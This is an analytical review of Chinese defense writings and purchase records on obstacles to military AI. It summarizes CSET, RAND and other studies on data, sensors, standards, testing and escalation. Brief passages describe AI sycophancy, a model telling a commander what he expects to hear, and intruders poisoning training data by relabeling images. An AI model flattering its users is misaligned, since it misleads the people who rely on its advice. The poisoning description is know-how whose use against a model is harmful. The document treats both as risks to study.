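# China's Military AI Roadblocks: what Chinese defense experts say stands in the way of intelligentized warfare

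## What the report studied and how

China has invested heavily in military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), but people outside the country know little about how well the effort is going. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) studied this question by examining 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, in which Chinese experts write for one another about obstacles to military AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the study in June 2024. Some of the experts belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and others are defense-industry engineers or civilian academics. They describe trouble with data, sensors, communications, network security, standards and testing, and many doubt that present AI systems are trustworthy enough for war.

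The study drew notice because most of the Chinese authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while US officials and technology executives commonly feared that China was about to overtake it. Two of the Chinese authors, at a Tsinghua University laboratory, wrote that China was "still in its infancy" in this field compared with other military powers. Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement. He explained his motives for the study in *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick*, a Lawfare podcast episode by McBrien, Bresnick and Patja (2024). People in government and industry kept telling him that China was catching up and cared little about the risks, but when he asked for evidence, they gave him spending figures or nothing he could cite.

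### Intelligentization and systems warfare

Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three overlapping stages, which Stokes (2024) defined in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms and equipment. Informatization means connecting them to networks such as GPS. Intelligentization means bringing AI, quantum computing, big data and other new technologies into use throughout the force. In 2017 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the PLA to reach basic mechanization by 2020 and to speed up intelligentization. In late 2020 the defense ministry declared mechanization basically achieved.

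The PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for an intelligentized war. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, written for the research organization CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 articles from Chinese party, state and military outlets. They found that most of the writers did not define the term, and those who did had not agreed on a definition. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called intelligentization a rare chance to "overtake on the curve", meaning to pass the United States while the technology of war is changing.

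Systems warfare, the PLA's theory of how it would win, holds that victory goes to the side whose sensors, networks, commanders and weapons work better together. That side wins by disabling the enemy's communications, logistics and command systems, without having to destroy every ship and aircraft. The idea draws partly on the American concept of network-centric warfare. AI would help find the weak points in the enemy's system and shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. The study discusses radio links and technical standards at length because a good algorithm adds little if the sensor feeding it is poor or its output cannot reach the weapon in time.

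### From the database to 59 articles

Bresnick took his articles from the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database that holds more than 90 percent of China's scholarly publications, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). He used a snapshot from March 30, 2023, and searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2020 to 2022 for pairs of terms. He paired "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability" each with "artificial intelligence" and with "machine learning", and he paired "weapon" only with "artificial intelligence". (Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little reason to strike first or to escalate a crisis.) The report's keyword table repeats the Chinese word for deterrence in the entries for "nuclear weapons", probably because of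 a typing error. If the search had the same error, it probably missed few papers, because the Chinese word for "nuclear weapon" contains the word for "weapon", which Bresnick also paired with "artificial intelligence".

Only two days after the snapshot, CNKI suspended downloads of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, according to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). The China Project reported in *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) that Georgetown was among the universities that lost part of their access. The suspension did not cover journal articles, but the council also complained of earlier limits on some journals and of index entries that disappeared along with the material they described. The snapshot may therefore have gaps that outsiders cannot measure.

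Bresnick told McBrien and colleagues that the search returned about 250 papers. Because the paired keywords also matched many papers unrelated to military AI, he read all the titles and abstracts, kept 130 papers, and read those in full. Of these, 59 discuss barriers to developing or fielding military AI. For each one, he logged the author's concerns about the current state of the technology, the difficulties the author saw in using it, and any recommendations.

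PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 articles, engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Of the remaining 11, eight list no affiliation, two come from companies without clear defense ties, and one comes from researchers affiliated with government ministries. Because PLA authors account for only about a third of the set, it would be wrong to cite the findings as the PLA's opinion. The journals have closer ties to the state than the authors do, with more than three-quarters of the articles appearing in journals managed by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies, including nine in *National Defense Technology*.

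Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career in China, so Bresnick did not rely only on explicit statements that the PLA was weak. When an author merely recommended developing a technology, he treated the recommendation as evidence that the author thinks the PLA needs to make progress there. This rule is sensible because counting only explicit admissions would miss a good deal, but it also means that ordinary planning can be counted as an admission of weakness. For example, some authors hope that quantum computing will one day merge data from many sensors, which tells us little about where China stands relative to anyone else. General complaints about AI raise a similar problem. Bresnick tries to separate problems specific to China from problems that every military has, but nearly all the worries he lists about trustworthiness concern AI in general.

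"China's Military AI Roadblocks" acknowledges most of its limits. Authors outside the PLA have little access to military secrets, and those inside it may not know of the latest advances or may not have permission to write about them. The report does not claim that any of these authors has influence, and it does not check their complaints against what is known of actual Chinese systems. Censors may have removed some publications, authors may have censored themselves, and CNKI may lack newer or more specialized journals. The report covers only technology, standards, and testing and evaluation (the trials by which a military decides whether a system works and can be relied on). It leaves out the problems of workforce and operational concepts that the articles also raise, so it cannot support the view that Chinese experts worry more about sensors than about the people who operate them.

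### What such a set of articles can show

China specialists call writings of this kind non-authoritative sources because they do not speak for the party. Joel Wuthnow, in The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* (2019), argued that they can be useful on questions the party has not yet settled. Intelligentized warfare seems to be one of those questions. He also warned that it is hard to tell well-informed Chinese experts from merely prolific ones. Journals have an advantage over newspapers on this subject. Nearly 70 percent of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed came from the *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, and they conceded that such outlets give technical questions little attention. The journal writers Bresnick studied include engineers writing about the equipment they work on, and he suspects that censors watch these writers less closely than they watch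 the mass media.

The 59 articles do not show how common the doubts are, because Bresnick selected them for discussing barriers. Another 71 relevant articles did not qualify. Even the resulting share, 45 percent, is a generous estimate of how many relevant articles mention a barrier, since an article could qualify by making a recommendation. Most of the authors think China is behind, but this finding can't be generalized either, because it comes from the same selected group. Bresnick also gives no tally for each obstacle. He writes of "some", "several" or "many" experts, and the endnotes sometimes cite fewer people than the plural implies. For example, he writes that "some authors" worry that configuration errors will cause security risks, but he cites only one article by one person.

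Other studies support at least the finding that Chinese defense experts believe China is behind. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the Chinese military believes it is losing the competition in AI. For an earlier CSET study, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, Ryan Fedasiuk read 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 and found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI. The belief was probably widespread, but Fedasiuk's result is a reason not to treat it as a measure of the actual gap.

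The choice of keywords most affects the report's findings on risk. Six of the seven pairs concern deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, and people who write about those subjects write about accidents and escalation. This makes it unsurprising that most of the scholars Bresnick cites think emerging technologies could harm strategic stability. The keywords should bias the findings on sensors or data links less, since the broad pair of "weapon" and "artificial intelligence" presumably brought in most of the engineering papers. The keywords do not include the PLA's own word for intelligentization or any terms for logistics or command.

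Even with this tilt, the authors do not all agree. Jia and Wang (2020) argue in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (Bresnick's endnotes give the title as "Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on War") that AI makes existing networked forces more effective and strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers, but does not affect the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence. Both are civilian academics, one at China Foreign Affairs University and the other at Peking University.

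Bresnick argues that Chinese authors have little reason to mislead foreigners by playing down their country's strength, because they write for other Chinese defense experts. This seems mostly right, although the authorities certainly knew that foreigners were reading. Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study* reported that China's internet regulator had accused CNKI, a Chinese scholarly database, of exposing sensitive information about key technologies. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that research by CSET and another American think tank helped to prompt the wider restrictions on Chinese data. The government began to shut foreigners out of CNKI, which it would hardly have done if it regarded the database as a way to deceive them.

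A more serious worry is that experts may stress gaps to win funding, and Bresnick's answer does not address it. An engineer who wants a larger research budget has to persuade Chinese officials, so the temptation to stress gaps is strongest when the readers are Chinese. Fedasiuk's study for CSET found that Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research and investment in AI. One of Bresnick's main sources on sensors is a vice chairman of the sensor industry's alliance, who calls the quality of Chinese sensors poor and asks for an industrial policy to fund the companies that make them. He may well be right about the sensors. Colleagues who know the field would notice an invented problem, so experts are more likely to overemphasize real problems than to make them up.

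Finally, some of the concerns the report presents as Chinese may be American concerns that Chinese writers were describing. At least seven of the titles in Bresnick's endnotes concern US programs. The most important is a 2020 article by Zeng Zilin on the US Army's measures to apply AI, the challenges it has met and the implications. Bresnick cites it in 13 notes, on topics including explainability, robustness, small datasets and testing. In three of those notes it is the only source, each time for the claim that networks trained on too little data generalize badly or are easy to fool. Zeng may well agree with these points and think they apply to China, since the article's title mentions implications as well as challenges. But an article about the US military's difficulties is weaker evidence of the PLA's difficulties than an article about the PLA would be. Similarly, the only source for two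 statements about the data links that future drones and drone swarms will need is an unsigned magazine article about Boeing's "Loyal Wingman", a drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters.

One of the report's reviewers raised a doubt of this kind. Bresnick cites two articles for the claim that cyberattacks could start and escalate wars, but in note 109 he records the reviewer's comment that Chinese defense analysts rarely discuss escalation from cyberattack to armed conflict. He concedes that the cited author may be relaying a view more common in American writing. Dahm had already observed Chinese military authors citing the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as evidence of American ambitions, which shows one way such ideas reach them. The doubt applies less to complaints that depend on Chinese circumstances, such as the shortage of combat data in a military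 that has not fought a war for more than four decades, than to general worries such as the opacity of neural networks.

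## The obstacles named in the articles of 2020 to 2022

In his summary, Bresnick says that the US military seems to share three of the seven kinds of obstacle in the 59 articles (trust, network security and communications). He says that the other four (data, sensors, standards, and testing and evaluation, or T&E) may weigh more on the PLA. This division is rough, since data, communications and cybersecurity each appear in both groups in his detailed findings. CSET's *Key Takeaways for “China’s Military AI Roadblocks”*, a one-page summary, says that the data and sensor problems "may be unique to the PLA". The evidence does not support the word "unique", since Bresnick did not compare the two countries systematically.

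### Trust in AI systems

Several authors called the AI of the time "weak", meaning that it handled specific tasks with clear requirements and boundaries. They thought it could not reason about abstract concepts or make value judgments, and so could not tell combatants from civilians. AI systems have become much better at abstract reasoning since 2022, so this complaint is more out of date than the others about trust.

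Explainability accounts for eight of the 20 entries in Bresnick's table of concerns about trust. A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a reason that an officer could check. If a decision support system (software that interprets information and proposes options to a commander) recommends striking a ship, the commander can't see whether the recommendation rests on the ship's radar emissions or on some quirk of the training images. The authors expect some soldiers to refuse to use a system they don't understand, and others to fall into automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. Urging soldiers to trust the system more would reduce refusals but worsen automation bias.

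Other entries in the table concern robustness. An adversarial sample is an input altered to make a model err, such as a vehicle painted with a pattern that makes an image classifier misidentify it. The experts also worry about bias in image recognition, which could produce false alarms, and about systems that strike civilians or friendly troops.

The table's entries on loss of control come from just two articles, both about law, but the subject may matter more in China than this suggests. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, pointed out that the Communist Party demands absolute control of the PLA, whereas anyone who launches an autonomous weapon hands control to software at some point. He wrote that current PLA doctrine does not accept this handover. If he is right, part of the trust problem is unique to China, although Bresnick lists it as shared. But Metcalf acknowledged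 that none of the military writings he read on AI ethics mentioned the Party's role, so the connection is his own inference.

Those writings show open disagreement about human control. In 2021 the *PLA Daily* printed a debate in which one writer expected unmanned systems to conduct nearly all combat, while the other insisted that humans must keep the "right to fire". In 2020 the newspaper had warned that responsibility for a mistaken attack would spread among designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors, making it hard to hold anyone to account.

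Bresnick found at least one author, Ma Zhixuan, who explicitly urges caution in applying military AI. Ma was writing about the US military's kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Articles about the US may still express their writers' own concerns, though the text alone rarely shows whether they do. According to Metcalf, PLA researchers avoid making policy recommendations, which are the Party's business, so they often raise a concern by summarizing foreign scholars who share it. He cites an article on lethal autonomous weapons by scientists at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, in which every reference was to a foreign publication.

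The articles offer few direct remedies for distrust. One predicts that explainability will become a focus of AI development, and several authors suggest better testing.

### Fears of escalation

The worst result the Chinese experts foresee is a crisis nobody can stop. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) describes several ways they think this could happen. AI may speed up operations until commanders have no time to think, and machines with delegated authority may react to each other's moves. A system that behaves unexpectedly may cause an accident that the other side mistakes for an attack. Some experts add that countries racing to keep up may field systems before testing them properly. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology expected military AI to increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises, and others wrote of "infinite escalation".

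Chinese military theorists have been more confident that Beijing can control a conventional crisis and even benefit from one. Official PLA guidance from 2013 said that measured escalation could help achieve political goals. Bresnick concludes that the experts appear to disagree with this theory. That wording may be too strong, because most of the theory predates military AI and does not address the conditions that worry them. Still, an officer who accepted their arguments would have less reason to treat a crisis as an opportunity.

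Huang Zhong (2020), in *Intelligent Autonomous Weapon*, asked whether states might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Huang is a civilian academic who, unlike many of the others, thought China's AI as a whole was not far behind the West's. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack and avoided disaster because people checked the warnings before acting. Huang argued that hypersonic missiles leave almost no time for such checks, so a state that keeps humans in charge risks losing its arsenal before it can respond. As machines become more accurate, it also becomes harder to argue that the technology is too immature to be given the decision. But a machine can still be wrong, and a state that let it decide would be risking its own survival.

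The argument depends on Huang's undefended assumption that a state must launch before the incoming missiles land. A country whose submarines or mobile launchers can survive a first strike has time to wait. But Huang thinks AI could put these forces at risk by helping an attacker find hidden launchers. Jia and Wang doubt that AI upsets nuclear deterrence at all (see the previous section).

### Data

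Some of the complaints about data concern record-keeping. Two writers from the Dalian Naval Academy, discussing naval gunnery, report that the navy records some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. This leads to errors and prevents other units from using the records to train their own systems. Another article says that the PLA keeps poor track of what data it has, so neither its own organizations nor its suppliers know what they could ask for. Units may also fail to share data. For example, Bresnick told McBrien and colleagues that one unit may hold excellent drone footage for training image recognition while another has none, and if they do not share, the second unit's development stalls.

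China lacks combat data because it has not fought a war in four decades, and digitizing would not supply that data. Its military data comes largely from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of combat. Simulations are slow and expensive, and military equipment produces much less data than civilian technology.

A model trained on exercises can fail in war even if it performs perfectly in exercises. During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. The model uses any pattern that helps with those examples, including patterns that have nothing to do with a real enemy. For example, a navy might train a model to recognize hostile ships from exercise recordings. The ships playing the enemy sail in a known area, leave their radars on and keep to a timetable, and the model may come to rely on these habits. Engineers would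 normally check the model on recordings set aside for testing, but these come from the same exercises and contain the same habits, so the model would score well and the engineers would not see the problem. A real enemy would switch off its radars, jam signals and send out decoys, and the model's accuracy could collapse.

Combat data is hard to label with the right answers. The director of an exercise knows which ship was which, but after a battle it may be impossible to establish whether a missile hit a launcher or a decoy, and a model trained on wrong labels will reproduce the errors. Some of the authors make this point, citing the fog of war and enemy deception. Even a country that has fought recent wars therefore does not automatically have good training data. One author doubts that any amount of data could give a weapon the equivalent of combat experience.

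The proposed remedies are sensible, but each has a weakness:

- **Simulated data.** Engineers can generate artificial examples or vary the real ones. This helps with conditions they can think of, such as fog or a different viewing angle. It can't supply the enemy tactics that they have failed to imagine.
- **Learning from small samples.** In transfer learning, engineers take a model trained on a similar problem with plenty of data and adjust it with a few military examples. Bayesian program learning tries to infer from a handful of examples the process that generated them. Both reduce the number of examples needed, but the few that remain must still resemble war.
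- **Human knowledge.** Experts can write what they know into a knowledge graph, a map of facts and relations that a machine can read. The PLA's experts, however, have no more recent experience of war than its databases do.
- **Commercial partners.** The Dalian authors want to hire data-processing companies to cut costs and improve quality, which fits China's policy of military-civil fusion. Specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science had already warned in 2019, according to Metcalf, that commercial AI systems might expose data about PLA personnel to hostile forces.

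Chinese defense experts also describe trouble processing the data China does collect. Radar, sonar and cameras produce information in different forms, which the PLA struggles to combine in real time. Some experts blame a lack of computing power, and a few call for domestic chips. Nearly all the articles appeared before the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, so they can't show how much the restrictions have hurt.

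Poor data management is a problem for both the Chinese and US militaries. In *The Battle with Data*, Whitty (2022) made much the same point to fellow US Marines, writing that AI needs good, labeled, organized data and that many systems prove fragile when the data is scarce or tainted. The lack of combat experience is more distinctively Chinese. According to Bresnick's interview with McBrien and colleagues, many Chinese sources worry that the war on terror gave the United States an advantage in both data and sensors.

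### Network security, sensors and communications

Several authors warn that an enemy who breaks into a network could contaminate the data on which an AI system trains, as well as steal information or shut the network down. If intruders relabel enough pictures of one type of aircraft as another, for instance, the finished model will confuse the two, and nothing in its code will look wrong. One author adds that the victim may never learn of the intrusion, which gives soldiers a further reason to distrust the system. Meeting the wish for more data would add to the risk, since a larger and more widely shared collection is harder to protect.

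Some authors recommend "zero trust" security, in which the network checks every user and device at each request, including those already inside. Others favor blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter unnoticed. Blockchain would help against later tampering but not against data that was false when entered. Bresnick treats network security as a shared problem, and the authors cite an American example, a 2011 cyberattack that affected drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

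Guo Yuansheng, the industry official mentioned in the previous section, makes the most detailed complaint about sensors. He writes that foreign manufacturers' long head start makes it hard for Chinese firms to enter the market. The trade conflict with the United States has also made the industry fear that buying advanced technology abroad will be "impossible". He asks for state funding for work on semiconductors, ceramics, polymers and optical fibers. The other authors mostly describe difficulties that any military would meet, such as detecting ships in rough seas or telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters. The claim that sensors are a particularly Chinese problem therefore depends heavily on Guo's article.

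Some authors propose compensating for poor sensor quality by deploying many sensors on satellites, at sea and in other domains. This works if the sensors make different errors, but adding more doesn't help if the same camouflage fools them all. More sensors also produce more data to transmit, and the authors already consider the PLA's communications inadequate. They write that video from drones strains the available bandwidth, and that much information never leaves the platform that collected it because transferring it in real time is often "impossible".

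Communication is most difficult under water. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater and sound carries little data, so an undersea drone cannot maintain a long-range link with its operators or coordinate closely with other forces. One proposed remedy is multi-hop transmission, in which each node passes the message to the next. For forces above the surface, proposed remedies include 5G and networks that reorganize themselves when they lose a node. Jia and Wang expect AI to encourage such decentralized networks, which they consider more flexible and more likely to survive an attack. Bresnick mostly treats communications as a shared problem, and little in these complaints is specific to China.

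Other authors would give the drones more autonomy so that they need the link less. This makes the trust problem worse, because operators can't correct a drone that has lost contact, and the authors fear losing control of such weapons more than almost anything else.

### Standards

Military standards are agreed specifications, such as those for data formats, interfaces and test methods. Without them, a drone from one company may be unable to read a target location sent by another company's radar. Two authors writing about unmanned equipment at sea complain that China develops it in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Others find a lack of standards for data collection and intelligent support equipment.

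Xu Chenhua (2020), in *Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry*, explained that the military can't simply borrow civilian standards because designers want intelligent weapons eventually to operate without direct human control while still cooperating closely with people, a combination that sets them apart from civilian AI products. Xu also called standards a means of seizing the technological high ground, which suggests that Chinese planners value them for more than compatibility. Xu works at a state electronics group's standardization center and so has a professional interest in the subject.

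The experts call for common standards for algorithms, data, networks and testing. They also want modular weapons, built from interchangeable parts so that the PLA can upgrade one part without redesigning the rest. Setting standards early prevents incompatible equipment from piling up, but because AI changes so fast, it may also lock in methods that soon become obsolete. The articles, as Bresnick describes them, do not discuss this tradeoff.

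Bresnick ranks weak standards and T&E among the most serious threats to China's plans. His evidence that China has more trouble with standards than the United States does is thin. According to one of his sources, the US military postponed expanding its unmanned forces because its own systems could not work together. He told McBrien and colleagues that China was having particular difficulty, but he called this his "sense" of the articles.

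### Testing and evaluation

Test and evaluation (T&E) is supposed to show soldiers when they can rely on a system, which makes it the main remedy for the trust problem. According to the articles, tests are expensive and can be dangerous, China lacks standards for conducting them, and experts do not know how to measure a machine's "intelligence". The most basic objection is that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

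An illustrative calculation, not taken from the articles, shows the size of the problem. Suppose ten battlefield conditions affect a drone, including visibility, wind, jamming and the number of civilians nearby, and each has five settings. That makes 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing them all at one field trial an hour, day and night, would take about 1,100 years. An eleventh such condition would multiply the total by five.

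Engineers have never tested ordinary weapons in every combination of conditions. They test a sample and assume that performance changes gradually between the tested points. A gun that works at 10 degrees and at 30 will almost certainly work at 20. This assumption is much weaker for a neural network, which can handle two similar scenes correctly and fail on a third that looks just like them to a person. An enemy will also search for the combinations that the testers missed. The Chinese experts are right that full evaluation is impossible, but test standards would still have to specify how large and varied a sample justifies sending the weapon into battle.

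The authors propose simulations, standard datasets for AI-guided missiles, and special test sites for unmanned equipment. Simulation would make millions of trials practical, but it brings back the data problem, because the simulated enemy behaves only as its programmers expect. Some authors also want everyone involved, from component makers to the troops, to test their part before anyone connects it to the rest. A drone would have to pass alone and then in a swarm. Testing a single drone wouldn't reveal, for example, that it may swerve away from one neighbor into the path of another, even if it avoids every obstacle when flying alone.

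Any military that wanted to use such weapons would face most of these difficulties. China seems to stand out for its inexperience. Bresnick told McBrien and colleagues that the Chinese appeared to be just beginning to work out how to test AI systems. In his report, he also notes that the articles contain more about how to build a testing regime than about what is wrong with the present one. That is consistent with a country that is starting late, but outsiders can learn little from it about the tests the PLA actually runs.

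### How the obstacles compound

In systems warfare, linked parts should achieve more together than apart, which one author calls a "1+1>2" effect, but a fault in one part also affects the others. Suppose a strike succeeds only if the sensor detects the target, the link delivers the data in time, the receiving system can read the format and the model identifies the target correctly. If each step works 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, the strike succeeds about 66 percent of the time. If the sensor's rate drops to 50 percent, the strike succeeds only about 36 percent of the time, and even a perfect model would raise that only to about 40 percent.

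Backup sensors and alternative data routes would make the chain less fragile, and the self-organizing networks that several authors recommend would provide some of them. But backups need common standards, since a weapon can't use a second radar if it can't process the radar's signals. Sharing data can also spread errors. If one sensor misidentifies a decoy as a warship and the network sends that report to every commander, ship and missile battery, they will all act on the same false picture, and their agreement will make it look more reliable than it is.

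## Evidence from PLA writings since 2024 and from purchase requests

The 59 articles end in 2022, just before large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that learn from vast amounts of text) came into wide use. Later evidence about the obstacles comes from what people in and around the PLA have written and what PLA units have tried to buy.

### Weak officers and flattering machines

The closest successor to Bresnick's study is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND. It reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, drawn from 16 journals and PLA media. Unlike Bresnick, the RAND researchers did not select articles for describing barriers, which gives some weight to the barriers they found. For some articles they had only an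 abstract or a summary. Abstracts of engineering papers tend to highlight results and leave out difficulties, so the review may understate the problems.

A shortage of real-world data remains one of PLA writers' main complaints. A newer concern, which Bresnick did not cover, is the people who use AI. The PLA has long criticized its officers for "five incapables": some cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle the unexpected. Wang and colleagues found PLA writers worrying that officers also know too little about AI. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that a model cannot take responsibility for its advice, so its users must ask the right questions and know its limits. Other writers propose standard courses and a library of teaching cases. One group suggests sending personnel to work temporarily on national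 construction projects that use AI.

Some PLA writers worry about hallucinations, in which a model outputs false information as if it were true. Others fear "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the system selects and stops looking for other explanations. Scholars add that AI makes mistakes no human would make, which users may overlook because they are hard to imagine.

In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about a related fault, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called this a "severe threat" and blamed it partly on training with human feedback. People who rate a model's answers often prefer ones that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. A commander who expects a landing on a certain beach may then get a well-argued confirmation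 from the model. Chinese experts writing from 2020 to 2022 worried mostly about systems that could not explain themselves, but a sycophantic model can give a clear explanation for a wrong answer.

The usual answer in *PLA Daily* is that humans remain in charge. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for phrases that leave the final decision to a human commander, and found 45 articles with such phrases in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of articles about AI grew from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this point rose only from about 5 percent to 6 percent. As Lim points out, these counts show what the institution is willing to keep printing, not what officers privately believe. A *PLA Daily* article of December 3, 2026, argued that algorithms calculate quickly but that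 humans make the value judgments and bear the final responsibility.

This answer depends on having good commanders, and Xi has been removing experienced ones. Of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, five are no longer on it. Lim thinks the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both stem from Xi's lack of full trust in his army's competence.

Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions, the main promise of intelligentization. They found no concrete application or published result for this or for groups of cooperating machines. They mention a state television report from January 2026, after their review period, in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology tested software that lets one operator direct more than 200 drones. Logistics was further along, and units in several regions had described using AI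 to manage their supplies.

### Do PLA authors write about escalation?

Several of the Chinese experts Bresnick reviewed warned of escalation, but Wang and colleagues found relatively little about it in PLA publications. They suggest that it may be a blind spot and offer three possible reasons: PLA researchers may not appreciate the risk, they may discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or the PLA may leave the subject to civilians.

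*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) reviews about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, 132 of which dealt with intelligentization. The dangers they describe include unmanned weapons that strike first without anyone intending it, and operations that move too fast for political leaders to control. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers. He counts the articles on each use of AI, such as 40 on military decisions and 27 on unmanned weapons, but not those on escalation, so there may be only a few.

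Secrecy can't fully explain the silence, because the army's official newspaper printed the warnings. Secrecy rules may have tightened after 2023, but in June 2026 the same newspaper still published a warning that AI that flatters its users could cause strategic miscalculation.

Bresnick's set includes civilians such as Huang Zhong, which explains part of the difference, but some of the warnings Bresnick cites came from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

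The choice of keywords and journals probably matters more. Bresnick's search terms favored articles on deterrence and nuclear weapons, whereas RAND's list of journals includes *Control Theory and Applications*, *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*. An engineer writing about a missile's flight path has no reason to discuss crisis management, and American engineering journals presumably seldom discuss it either.

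This does not explain everything, because Wang and colleagues also searched *PLA Daily*, where Takagi had found his examples. They do not list their search terms for the news media, but a search for terms related to combat applications would have missed many essays on risk. One of their sources, by scholars at the National University of Defense Technology, warns that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. The warning concerns how wars start, but it refers to American behavior rather than the PLA's.

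The disagreement seems to come mostly from the studies' different sources. PLA authors write about escalation in essays on theory, but PLA engineers seldom mention it. None of the three studies can show how much thought commanders give to escalation.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

Purchase documents have one advantage over articles because a unit asking for bids normally expects to spend money. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou 2025) covers 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, picked out of a much larger number of procurement documents using keywords and a language model. The 2,090 notices that state a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Data for early 2023 are incomplete, but awards made from May to December rose 20 percent (the study gives 16), from 1,039 in 2023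 to 1,249 in 2024.

State-owned companies won the largest contracts, averaging about $747,000. But of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that report no state ownership, the kind of supplier that military-civil fusion aims to attract. Their contracts averaged about $170,000.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied an earlier stage of procurement. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal (RFPs) from the same two years. An RFP is a public notice in which a PLA unit describes what it wants and invites bids. They read a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, sensing and targeting. They do not count the requests by type, because many are vague or combine several tasks. They also do not cite individual documents, which are sensitive and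 no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their descriptions.

The requests varied widely. Some units wanted decision support systems to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media. One wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Units also asked for software to generate deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and software to detect them. Many requests concerned detecting submarines and other underwater objects. Others were for ways to clean up weak signals from a single sensor, combine data from different sensors or move data between networks. These requests fit the earlier complaints about sensors and communications, but other militaries want similar tools, so the requests do not show a weakness particular to China.

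Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is buying prototypes and expects many of them to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems. This pattern is probably due in part to the use of public purchase requests, which leave out classified projects and which the PLA seems to use largely to reach companies outside the traditional defense industry. Larger AI programs may exist with no public record.

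Probasco and colleagues also suggest that the PLA wants decision support systems partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment. The worries about AI literacy cast doubt on this remedy, because an officer who cannot judge a situation alone is also unlikely to notice when the software is wrong about it. The software could still help with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as listing which missile batteries are within range of a target. Relying on it to decide whether to fire would be much less safe.

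By 2025, PLA units were asking for general-purpose models by name. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe an August 2025 request for a system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The system was to translate, extract information, answer questions, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

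Some units also wanted American chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which are subject to US export controls, to model how objects appear to radar-type and infrared sensors. A July 2025 request was for a server with Nvidia's H20 chips. McFaul and Bresnick say there have been hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware since 2023, but they can't tell how much of it the PLA uses. Many other requests require domestic technology.

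A report by two committees of the US House of Representatives found more requests of this kind, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The earliest, from October 2024, was for a model from the Chinese company Zhipu for a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

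An RFP shows only what a unit wants. A company still has to bid, the unit has to award a contract, the product has to arrive and work, and the troops have to learn the system and keep using it after the first exercise. A contract award is evidence of one further step. The request for a DeepSeek-based command system could have led to a working swarm, a failed prototype or no acceptable bid, and the RFP alone doesn't show which.

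### Signs of use in 2026

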